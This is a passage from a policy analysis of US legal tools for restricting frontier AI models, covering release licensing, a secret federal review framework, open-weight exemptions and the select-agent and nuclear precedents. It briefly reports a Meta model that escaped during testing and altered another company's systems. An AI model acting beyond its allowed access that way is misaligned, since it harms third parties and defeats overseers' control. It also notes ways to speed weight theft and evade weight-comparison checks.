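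Finally, the regulator needs the power to revoke a licence. US administrative law generally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it revokes one, except where public safety requires faster action. Revocation works on a closed model because the developer can switch it off, but it has no effect on copies of a model that has already been published. The regulator therefore has to make the right decision before it allows publication.

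An export rule covers only transfers to foreign countries or foreign people. If an American criminal uses an American model to attack a hospital in Ohio, nothing has been exported. A release licence would cover that case, and the regulator would not have to argue that answering a prompt is an export.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. It directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's benchmarks are classified and measure only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

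The order also directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold, then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners. The order sets no date for release to the public.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models. This disclaimer only stops officials from treating the section as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves the agencies' existing powers, including BIS's export powers, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Anthropic therefore could not have used the disclaimer to fight the export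 order.

The president could not have done much more by himself. Just Security argues that he would have needed a statute to impose licensing, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt without plausible statutory backing.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while the agencies were still designing the framework. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to limit the rollout, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman had told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

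On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* dates the formal practice of government approval for public releases to this decision.

The restriction lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI could legally have refused it, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion LegalTech could ask a court to strike down the letter to Anthropic, but a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had no government decision to challenge because OpenAI had agreed to wait.

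Some of Trump's allies disliked the result. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable, warned that restricting America's best models could undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, and the next day it briefed companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It did not publish the text. The framework is not classified, but an official told reporters that this didn't mean it would be "broadcast" to everyone. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, the non-profit group Protect Democracy asks a court to order quick disclosure of the text, the participants and the claimed legal authority.

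Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither clearly. While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from various agencies take part in the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

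Those security terms help with containment whatever the review finds, because they make theft harder during the weeks when a new model is most valuable. But outsiders can't check how strict the terms are, or what happens to a company that breaks them after agreeing to them.

### The exemption for open-weight models

According to Axios, the framework excludes all open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. The difference matters little in practice, because Chinese developers were never likely to volunteer for review. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

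Before release, every model is held privately on its developer's servers, so whether the framework covers it depends on what the owner plans to do with it. An owner can take a model well above the NSA's threshold out of the review by deciding to publish the weights.

Export law has the same gap. Developers find the voluntary review hard to refuse because they risk a letter like the one Anthropic received, but BIS has little power over technology that its owner has put on a public website. So the administration gave up less than it might seem by exempting open models, because it had few legal means of forcing their owners to take part.

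In *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exemption partly on the grounds that users will fine-tune a published model, combine it with tools and create thousands of variants. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, but would still leave the model with "a misleading government-approved glow". He would concentrate testing on systems that can act, such as an agent with passwords and a live network connection.

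Users can strip the safeguards out of a published model, which is a good argument against certifying those safeguards. It is a weaker argument against testing what the model can do. If the original model can break into a hospital network once its safeguards are off, most modified versions can too, and a tester can find that out before release.

Supporters also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', a point Microsoft (2026) makes in an open letter on open-weight models. Oktenli adds that mandatory testing would favour the largest companies, which can afford months of legal costs, and would help China by slowing American open models.

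In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes both banning open models and exempting them from the government's review. He uses Meta as his example. A testing firm's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a security test, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for that version to face less testing than the closed one merely because Meta made a different business decision.

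He is less convincing on safeguards. Users can remove them from open models, and he replies that distillation and fine-tuning can remove them from closed models too. But a closed model's developer, unlike an open model's, can shut the account of someone who does this through its service.

A better reason for reviewing open models before release is that a developer cannot withdraw published weights if testers later discover a danger. Suppose testers need 20 days after release to discover that a model can take over hospital networks. If the model is a closed service, the developer can then withdraw it, whereas publishing the weights leaves hospitals exposed until they fix their systems. Early review is more useful for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability, but the framework applies it only to the closed one.

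In August, Trump administration officials told companies that they were considering extending the AI framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that many of the best open models are Chinese, so a mandatory review of American open models alone could send users to Chinese ones.

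### Is the review really a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right have called it a licensing regime. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had created involuntary preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" when discussing a White House request about Mythos that Anthropic could in theory have ignored.

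Adam Conner gives the most developed version of this argument in the Center for American Progress article. He argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that the order, the export letter, the limited release and the secret framework together amount to one. He worries in particular that an administration could show favouritism by secretly making one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other, or by holding back one company's model while a competitor releases its own.

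Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, again calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His open questions include which models it covers, who has seen its rules, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question directly affects safety, because Britain's AISI also tests advanced models and the framework's terms might delay its access to them.

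No US statute forbids an American company to release an untested model, so the critics' description is wrong as a matter of law. It is largely right in effect for the few companies with the most advanced closed models. These companies need foreign customers and foreign engineers, and BIS has shown that it can cut off both in an evening. They also lack the protections that a licensing statute would normally give applicants, such as published criteria, written reasons and a clear route to appeal. For a company that publishes its weights, the description is wrong in practice too, because the company needs no formal or informal approval.

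### Rules with a statute behind them

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the opposite of the American exemption. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, though the developer can contest this. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

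The EU AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose AI model without prior approval, so it isn't a licensing system. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can reach the developer and the European sites that host the model file, but not the copies on private computers.

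China requires a security assessment and a registration before a company offers the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. According to the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, registration has turned into licensing, and the government can now veto the AI products its citizens use and the content those products produce. The rules target services inside China and mostly concern content. They are not designed to stop Chinese companies from releasing models that are good at hacking to the rest of the world, and the companies keep doing so.

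California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires a government licence, so a developer that discloses its risks honestly may still release the model.

| | US framework | EU AI Act | China's registration | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
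| What brings a model in | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | A public service in China that could influence opinion | A large developer's advanced model |
| Approval needed before release | Not in law | No | Yes, in practice | No |
| Open weights | Exempt as of August 2026 | Covered if they pose systemic risk | Covered when a company runs them as a public service | Covered |
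| Power to stop a release | None of its own | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Refusal of registration | None |

### Proposals for a power to block a model

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. Conner describes both bills as early attempts to deal with the government's power to restrict models. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, wants a civilian agency because it can be "seen and questioned". Both bills were still at an early stage in August, when Conner was urging Congress to begin hearings.

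Dario Amodei's proposal, which has not been adopted, would let the government block a model after an outside assessment. It would go further than the June order by requiring tests of open models too. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open weights. Amodei denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Anthropic would gain if the government held back strong open models, which is a reason to look closely at who would assess them.

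Conner proposes giving the government a temporary power to restrict a model, open or closed, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Under this design, the government could have acted against Fable the same evening but would have had to produce its evidence soon afterwards.

### Measuring danger

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models more openly if they pass a rigorous risk assessment. They also found that no commonly adopted standard exists for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish.

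Because few models are dangerous, even a good test could flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers submit 50 models in a year and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would on average flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones. If the regulator refused a licence to every flagged model, nearly three-quarters of the refusals would be errors. The regulator could reduce these errors by testing flagged models again, which takes time, or by requiring stronger evidence before refusing a licence, which lets more dangerous models through.

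Outsiders could help to improve the tests if they could see the results, but officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Keeping the benchmark questions secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but this doesn't justify hiding the testing procedure.

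### Incumbents and officials

Licensing tends to favour companies that already have lawyers and government contacts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Semafor reports industry concern that companies that were not briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

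Companies also lobby for exemptions, which can be as valuable to some of them as licensing requirements are to others. MacCarthy attributes the open-weight exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes its own open models. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary the week before the briefing.

Requiring approval also gives officials leverage over laboratories. The James Madison Institute warns that when approval is the only remaining obstacle to a laboratory's revenue, an administration can extract concessions unrelated to safety. Published criteria and quick access to a court would limit this but would also slow the regulator. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of the usual procedural steps, but that would weaken the same protections.

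### Evasion and a ban on open weights

A US licensing law would work best on an American developer that has not yet released its model, because the regulator knows who the developer is and has only one place to look for the weights. It would work much less well on models that a foreign company has already published, for which a licence requirement becomes a ban.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, a November 2026 essay for Lawfare, John Speed Meyers and two co-authors ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's or company's control over the technology it depends on.

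A ban on a model could forbid developers to publish it, websites to host it, or cloud companies to run it for customers. It could also forbid possession, which would bind everyone with a copy and raise other problems. MacCarthy relies on restricting websites and cloud companies. He argues that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A banned model would survive in obscure parts of the internet, but ordinary companies would not look for it there.

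MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies, but they are not the main danger. A hosting ban would stop careless users and some amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service or a competent criminal gang could get the weights through file-sharing networks, as people did with LLaMA's weights, and run them on its own computers. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore companies and servers, so he proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks. He would require developers to pass the safety review to enter the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

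The administration has considered narrower measures against Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 it discussed letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively cut off US access without a government licence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares such bans to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars.

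The sovereignty problem is most serious for America's allies. If the United States required a government licence to publish a model's weights and seldom granted one, a European hospital that wanted to run a model on its own machines might have to use a Chinese one.

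## Rules on who may possess: the select agent precedent

A rule on who may possess a model's weights would bind everyone with a copy, including the company that trained the model, a thief and anyone who found the file online. No US law treats weights this way. The nearest precedent is the law on select agents. These are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, that only registered institutions and cleared people may hold.

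### From transfers to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with ties to the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection in Maryland, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The collection's staff grew suspicious when he called to ask why the order was late. Prosecutors could charge him with fraud because he had lied to get the bacteria, but possessing them was not a crime. He pleaded guilty and got probation.

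Congress responded in 1996 by telling the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. A laboratory then had to register if it shipped or received a listed agent, but not if it only kept stocks it already had, such as anthrax.

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress responded that October with the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime for "restricted persons" to possess select agents, according to a 2019 report of the U.S. Congress. In June 2002 a second Act extended registration to laboratories that merely held an agent. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) put this into effect that December.

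The 1996 approach of regulating only transfers would be especially weak for model weights, because a single transfer may be enough to put a weight file beyond anyone's control.

### How the programme works

The Federal Select Agent Program, which HHS runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, regulates listed agents and toxins. In the Code of Federal Regulations, HHS's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists 36 that HHS alone regulates and eight that both departments regulate. The Department of Agriculture has a separate list for animal and plant diseases. The rules exclude agents in their natural environment, so a farmer whose soil contains anthrax spores isn't violating them. Small amounts of some toxins are also exempt (up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin, but only 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin). The rules do cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.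 HHS can exclude a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence.

An institution needs a certificate of registration before it may possess, use or transfer anything on the list. The certificate covers particular agents and activities at one site and lasts up to three years. The institution must name a Responsible Official, who ensures that it complies. Government officials inspect the laboratory before they issue the certificate.

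The FBI then checks the records of everyone who will have access, and repeats the check at least every three years. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars several groups:

- people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people who have been in a mental institution by formal commitment, or whom a court has found mentally incompetent
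- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- people who are in the United States unlawfully
- citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
- members and agents of terrorist organisations, and agents of those governments

According to the programme's guidance, *Security Risk Assessments*, "access" includes the ability to gain possession of an agent, so even someone who only has a key to the freezer needs clearance.

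Once registered, an institution must follow a written security plan, keep an inventory of what it stores, and get approval before each transfer. It must report any theft, loss or accidental release immediately. Inspectors can arrive unannounced. The institution needs separate permission for a few experiments, such as making an agent drug-resistant in a way that could make the disease harder to control.

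The criminal penalties apply even if no one is hurt. A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum is five years for anyone else who knowingly possesses one without the required registration, and for anyone who transfers one to a person they have reason to believe is unregistered. No one may possess smallpox except under the authority of the HHS Secretary, and the minimum sentence for violating that rule is 25 years.

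A criminal law that depends on a regulatory list can fail simply because its reference to the list goes out of date. In 2004 Congress tied the ban on possession by restricted persons to two numbered sections of the regulations. HHS then renumbered the sections, which left ricin and many other agents outside the ban. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge for this reason in 2018, and Congress corrected the reference the next year. A law on AI models would refer to a list that changed far more often.

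### What it has achieved and what it has cost

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had clearance, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report. About a third of the institutions were universities or colleges. Officials carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers that year, and they suspended or revoked no registrations.

Institutions reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses were record-keeping errors, and the institution later recovered the agent in the ninth. There were also 273 accidental releases, a category that includes needlestick injuries and spills, but none made anyone ill. Since the programme began in 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported cases in the general public.

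This is a good record, but it's hard to know how much of it is due to the rules. Terrorists rarely stole pathogens from American laboratories before 2003 either. And an institution can only report the loss of something it knows it has. In 2014 workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox from the 1950s that nobody had recorded. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* reports at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered facilities since 2003.

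The screening stops few people. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons in 2024, seven for being in the country unlawfully and six for past convictions. The check would probably not have stopped the anthrax attacks that led Congress to pass the law. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008 before any trial, and the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job gave him a legitimate reason to have anthrax. Ivins continued to work with it for years after the checks began.

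The government has since added stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. Institutions must assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access, and must keep watching for warning signs afterward. Just over half of registered institutions hold a Tier 1 agent.

In the worst known failure, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, sent live anthrax spores that it had supposedly killed with radiation to almost 200 laboratories over about a decade. The error was discovered in 2015, when a private laboratory found live anthrax in one of the samples. Dead anthrax is exempt from the rules, so the recipients had no reason to be registered for it. The regulations now exempt killed material only after a laboratory has confirmed by testing that its method of killing the agent works.

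In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied papers on anthrax and Ebola to see whether the rules had damaged science. More people published on each agent after 2002, and more institutions worked together, so the researchers didn't find the exodus that some scientists had feared. However, authors left the field faster than in a comparison group, and American collaboration with foreign scientists shrank in part of the anthrax research. The largest effect was on cost, since each published paper took roughly two to five times as much federal money as before. Some of that increase may reflect the surge in funding after the attacks, which would have paid for buildings and equipment as well as papers.

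Registration can also be very slow. The programme approved seven new institutions in 2024, one of which had applied in 2019.

### A weight file under the same rules

A regulator can put Ebola virus on the select agent list and leave it there for decades. New AI models appear every few weeks, so a list of named models would always be out of date, and it would omit the most dangerous models, which would be unreleased and unknown to the regulator. A workable list would have to describe abilities, such as breaking into a defended hospital network without human help, and developers would need to test for them during training.

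The list would also need to cover modified versions. The smallpox statute does this by including any derivative of the main smallpox virus that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. A regulator could similarly compare two weight files, which would catch most fine-tuned copies because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But someone could evade the test by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the order of the weights without changing what the model does. A model made by distillation would have entirely different weights. So the comparison could only supplement a test of ability.

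Developers would presumably seek exclusions for models from which they had removed the dangerous ability, as laboratories do for weakened strains. The Dugway case is a reason to be cautious about such claims. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a similar problem with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses, and the fine-tuned model had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. A regulator should therefore grant an exclusion only after its own testers have tried hard to restore what the developer removed.

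The developer, any cloud company that stores the weights, and any outside laboratory that receives a copy for testing would need to register. If each certificate covered one site, every data centre running the model would need its own. Customers who only send prompts would not need to register because they never hold the weights. That makes the system manageable, but a possession rule would not have covered the forum users who got into Mythos or the Chinese firms that distilled American models.

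*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes how President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models, and how they protected them. Nobody needed permission to hold a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

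Under the programme's definition of access, everyone who could copy the weights would need clearance, including system administrators who had never opened the file. If ten companies each gave 400 people that ability (both numbers are invented), the FBI would have to clear 4,000 people, fewer than half the number who now have clearance for select agents.

The current list of restricted persons would screen people poorly, though. It would bar an Iranian engineer on a work visa, whatever her views, but not a Chinese engineer, because the State Department designates Iran, and not China, as a sponsor of terrorism. Nothing reported about Linwei Ding would have barred him when he joined Google in 2019. A law on weights would need something closer to the continuing checks for Tier 1 agents, including questions about outside jobs and foreign business interests.

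An inventory of pathogens records vials, and an inspector can open the freezer and count them. A model that serves millions of customers exists in thousands of copies, which the company's software creates and deletes as demand changes, so counting them would be pointless. The inventory would instead have to list the places where the weights may exist and log every time someone moved them into or out of those places. Inspectors would examine the logs and try to get a file out unnoticed, so they would need to be good hackers, a skill that inspecting freezers has not required.

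**What would happen to the owner.** Publishing the weights would amount to transferring them to millions of unregistered people. Under a rule modelled on the select agent statute, the owner could therefore go to prison for it, even though the statute has no separate ban on publication. The rule would do this without relying on export law, and the company could not escape it by choosing open release. (It would also face a free-speech challenge that a rule about anthrax does not.)

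### How far the comparison holds

Pathogens copy themselves, which weakens the common objection that weights can be copied perfectly and pathogens can't. Someone who takes a drop from a flask of anthrax can grow as much as he likes, and the flask looks the same afterward, so the inventory of vials has always been an imperfect guide to who has what. But growing anthrax takes equipment, time and skill, and a careless thief may infect himself. Copying a weight file is safe and requires no scientific skill, and the copy can be on another continent within hours.

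Investigators also have less evidence to work with after model weights are stolen. In the anthrax case, they traced the spores towards a particular flask by looking for rare mutations. Copies of a weight file are identical, so a leaked copy doesn't reveal its source. A developer could make copies traceable by making different tiny, harmless changes to the numbers in each site's copy, provided the thief didn't know to scramble them.

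The size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat, because large files take longer to steal. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could send that out in about two and a quarter hours over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, he would need more than nine days, or more than two if he had compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. Answers to customers are short pieces of text, so a company could tolerate a fairly tight limit, and a possession law could require one.

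Cost also limits the number of holders. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and they do it in data centres that are hard to hide. The select agent programme has never had so few holders to oversee, and most of these companies already employ large security teams. A stolen copy could reach many more people, without such teams, but running a very large model for many users takes expensive hardware, which limits what most of them could do with it.

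These advantages disappear once the weights are public. When HHS added the SARS virus to the select agent list in October 2012, some people already held samples. HHS gave all of them about two months to declare what they had, and gave unregistered holders six months to meet all the rules. That worked for a virus kept in a limited number of laboratory freezers. The holders of a popular open-weight model include students, hospitals and hobbyists around the world, most of whom would never hear of the new rule.

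Many of the relevant files are already publicly available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 of the most advanced AI tools for biology. Of those it rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Making it a crime to hold these tools would turn many legitimate scientists into offenders, and a terrorist could still keep an encrypted copy on a memory stick.

The select agent rules make allowance for innocent holders. A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample doesn't need to have registered in advance if it reports the discovery and destroys or transfers the sample within seven days. A law on weights could give people who innocently download leaked weights, like the student, a similar period to report and delete them. Unlike trade-secret law, a possession rule would require her to delete her copy however many other people had one. But the government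 would have to find her, and prosecuting thousands of people like her would be impractical and unfair.

Another difficulty is that a list of restricted AI models would quickly go out of date. Anthrax is as dangerous now as it was in 1950, but a closed model's lead over open-weight models at hacking lasts only a few months, much less time than some institutions wait for a select agent certificate. Once an equivalent model is public, a rule that protects the old closed one mostly burdens its lawful users. HHS does remove agents from its list, and in January 2025 it removed three species of *Brucella* that were among the agents institutions registered most often. A sensible law for AI models would make every listing expire after perhaps six months unless the regulator showed that the ability was still scarce.

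So the precedent best fits the few closed models that have a demonstrated dangerous ability and no public equivalent. Even for these models, applying it may bring a delay of months rather than decades, but that would be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

### Public ownership of nuclear material

For nuclear material, Congress once went further than restricting possession. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, which the law now calls special nuclear material. This left no private owner who could undermine the policy by selling the material or giving it away. The Act also restricted information about nuclear weapons, which is a separate kind of control.

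In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build reactors. The government issued licences to hold the fuel but kept title to it, so power companies had to lease their uranium. The industry disliked this, and in 1964 Congress permitted private ownership. Companies still need a government licence to possess the material, as they did before 1964. The controls survived the end of mandatory public ownership, so they evidently didn't depend on it.

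Public ownership was also much easier in 1946 than it would be for AI. The government had built the plants that made the material and had no private industry to dispossess. Today private companies own the leading models and most of the hardware, and taking the models would raise the question of compensation. Public ownership would not make a weight file harder to steal. It would remove the risk that a company publishes the weights for profit, but a licence that forbids publication would do the same. It would also give whoever was in government sole control of the most capable models, with no private owner able to object.

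### Existing powers and a new law

Bullock and colleagues, who work on law and AI policy, think it unlikely that the government could simply extend the select agent programme to AI. The 2002 Act requires HHS to set up safeguards that "prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. On a very broad reading, a model that can explain how to make a listed virus is a means of access, so HHS could regulate who holds it. They note that one scholar has used similar reasoning to argue that HHS could make DNA synthesis companies check their orders against a database of dangerous pathogens.

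But HHS has read its own powers much more narrowly, and it lacks the staff and expertise to oversee general-purpose models. Bullock and colleagues think HHS might be able to supervise specialised models for drug discovery or gene editing. Even the broadest reading of its powers would not cover a model whose only dangerous ability was hacking, since no pathogen is involved.

Bullock and colleagues also consider the law against biological weapons, which forbids knowingly helping anyone develop one. The government could argue that a company breaks this law if it publishes a model it knows to be useful for making such weapons, and could ask a court to stop the release. Nobody has tried this, and Bullock and colleagues doubt that a court would treat publishing a general tool as knowing assistance. A lasting system of possession control would therefore need a new statute.

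*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also draws on the programme. It reviews seven industries in which accidents can be very serious, including nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines, and identifies biological agents as among the closest to AI because of how fast, widely and irreversibly the harm can spread. The paper focuses on models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release, and recommends that companies decide who may use such a model according to need and possibly security clearance. Rules on possession have the advantage of covering a model before release. A government licence for release does nothing about a dangerous model that sits on a company's servers for six months before launch, when it would be most attractive to thieves.

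*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines security rules in other American industries, including nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid and payment cards, but not select agents. It finds that a system of security rules needs an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Companies complied less where any of these was weak. The chemical rules also show that a programme needs lasting political support, since Congress let their legal authority expire in 2023.

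For AI, Mitch and colleagues outline several options. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to set standards for developers of high-risk models. The institute would inspect developers in person and have government hackers test their defences. It could fine a company that fell short or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and compliance, but they expect it to burden the industry most and worry that small companies could not afford it. The experience with select agents supports that worry, since each anthrax paper cost much more after 2002.

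The lighter options are security conditions for selling AI to the government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. Each would probably make theft harder at a lower cost. But a company could opt out of any of them, so none would stop an owner that decided to publish its weights.

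## Classification and secrecy orders for privately made models

A rule on who may hold a model's weights would still let the holders explain how they trained it. Classification, the system by which the US government makes information officially secret, restricts knowledge as well as files and applies to both Americans and foreigners. But ordinary classification covers government information, and private companies make the leading models. Two older laws, on nuclear energy and patents, do impose secrecy on private work.

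### Why ordinary classification does not cover a private model

The rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official with the authority to classify may use it only if:

- the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it on the government's behalf
- the information concerns one of eight listed subjects, such as weapons, intelligence or weaknesses in infrastructure
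- the official can identify or describe damage to national security that could reasonably follow from disclosure.

If a company trains a model with its own money and keeps it on its own servers, no official can classify the model, however dangerous it is, because the government does not own or control it. This applies even to a model that can break into military networks, although such a model concerns a subject listed as eligible for classification and officials could easily describe the damage from disclosing it.

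A government contract could make a private company's model eligible for classification. If the Defense Department pays a company to train a hacking model, the company produces the model for the government, so the department can classify the weights. A contractor or grantee that creates something it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This doesn't extend to everything else the company makes, so selling the Pentagon a chatbot doesn't put the company's next model under government control.

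Government funding has a similar effect only if the terms of the grant give the government enough control over the results. Bullock and colleagues think the government is reasonably likely to use funding conditions to regulate advanced models. It could require developers to accept classification in exchange for funding, but a company that doesn't need the money can decline the grant.

The government can also control a copy of a model without controlling the original. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal cases, because the supercomputer there is on a classified network with no connection to the internet. If the laboratory trained its copy further on secret weapons data, it could classify the new weights, and OpenAI could still sell access to the original.

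Officials who test a private model can classify the test results without classifying the model, because they produced the results. The company might then learn that its model had crossed the government's threshold for hacking ability, but only employees with security clearance could learn why. A few weeks of access to a model on the company's servers probably does not amount to government control of it. If it did, developers would have a strong reason to avoid the voluntary review.

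### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act automatically restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making special nuclear material or using it to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the restriction begins when the information comes into existence, whoever creates it. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

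A person who communicates restricted data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as the government did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb.

A model that has learned enough physics might work out a design that nobody gave it, as Phillips did. Zhang and Henderson distinguish two cases. If a closed model's developer can filter its answers, perhaps only an answer that contains the design is restricted. If the public can extract the design from an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be restricted from the moment training put the information there. The Act would therefore most heavily restrict publication, which export law and the federal review mostly don't restrict.

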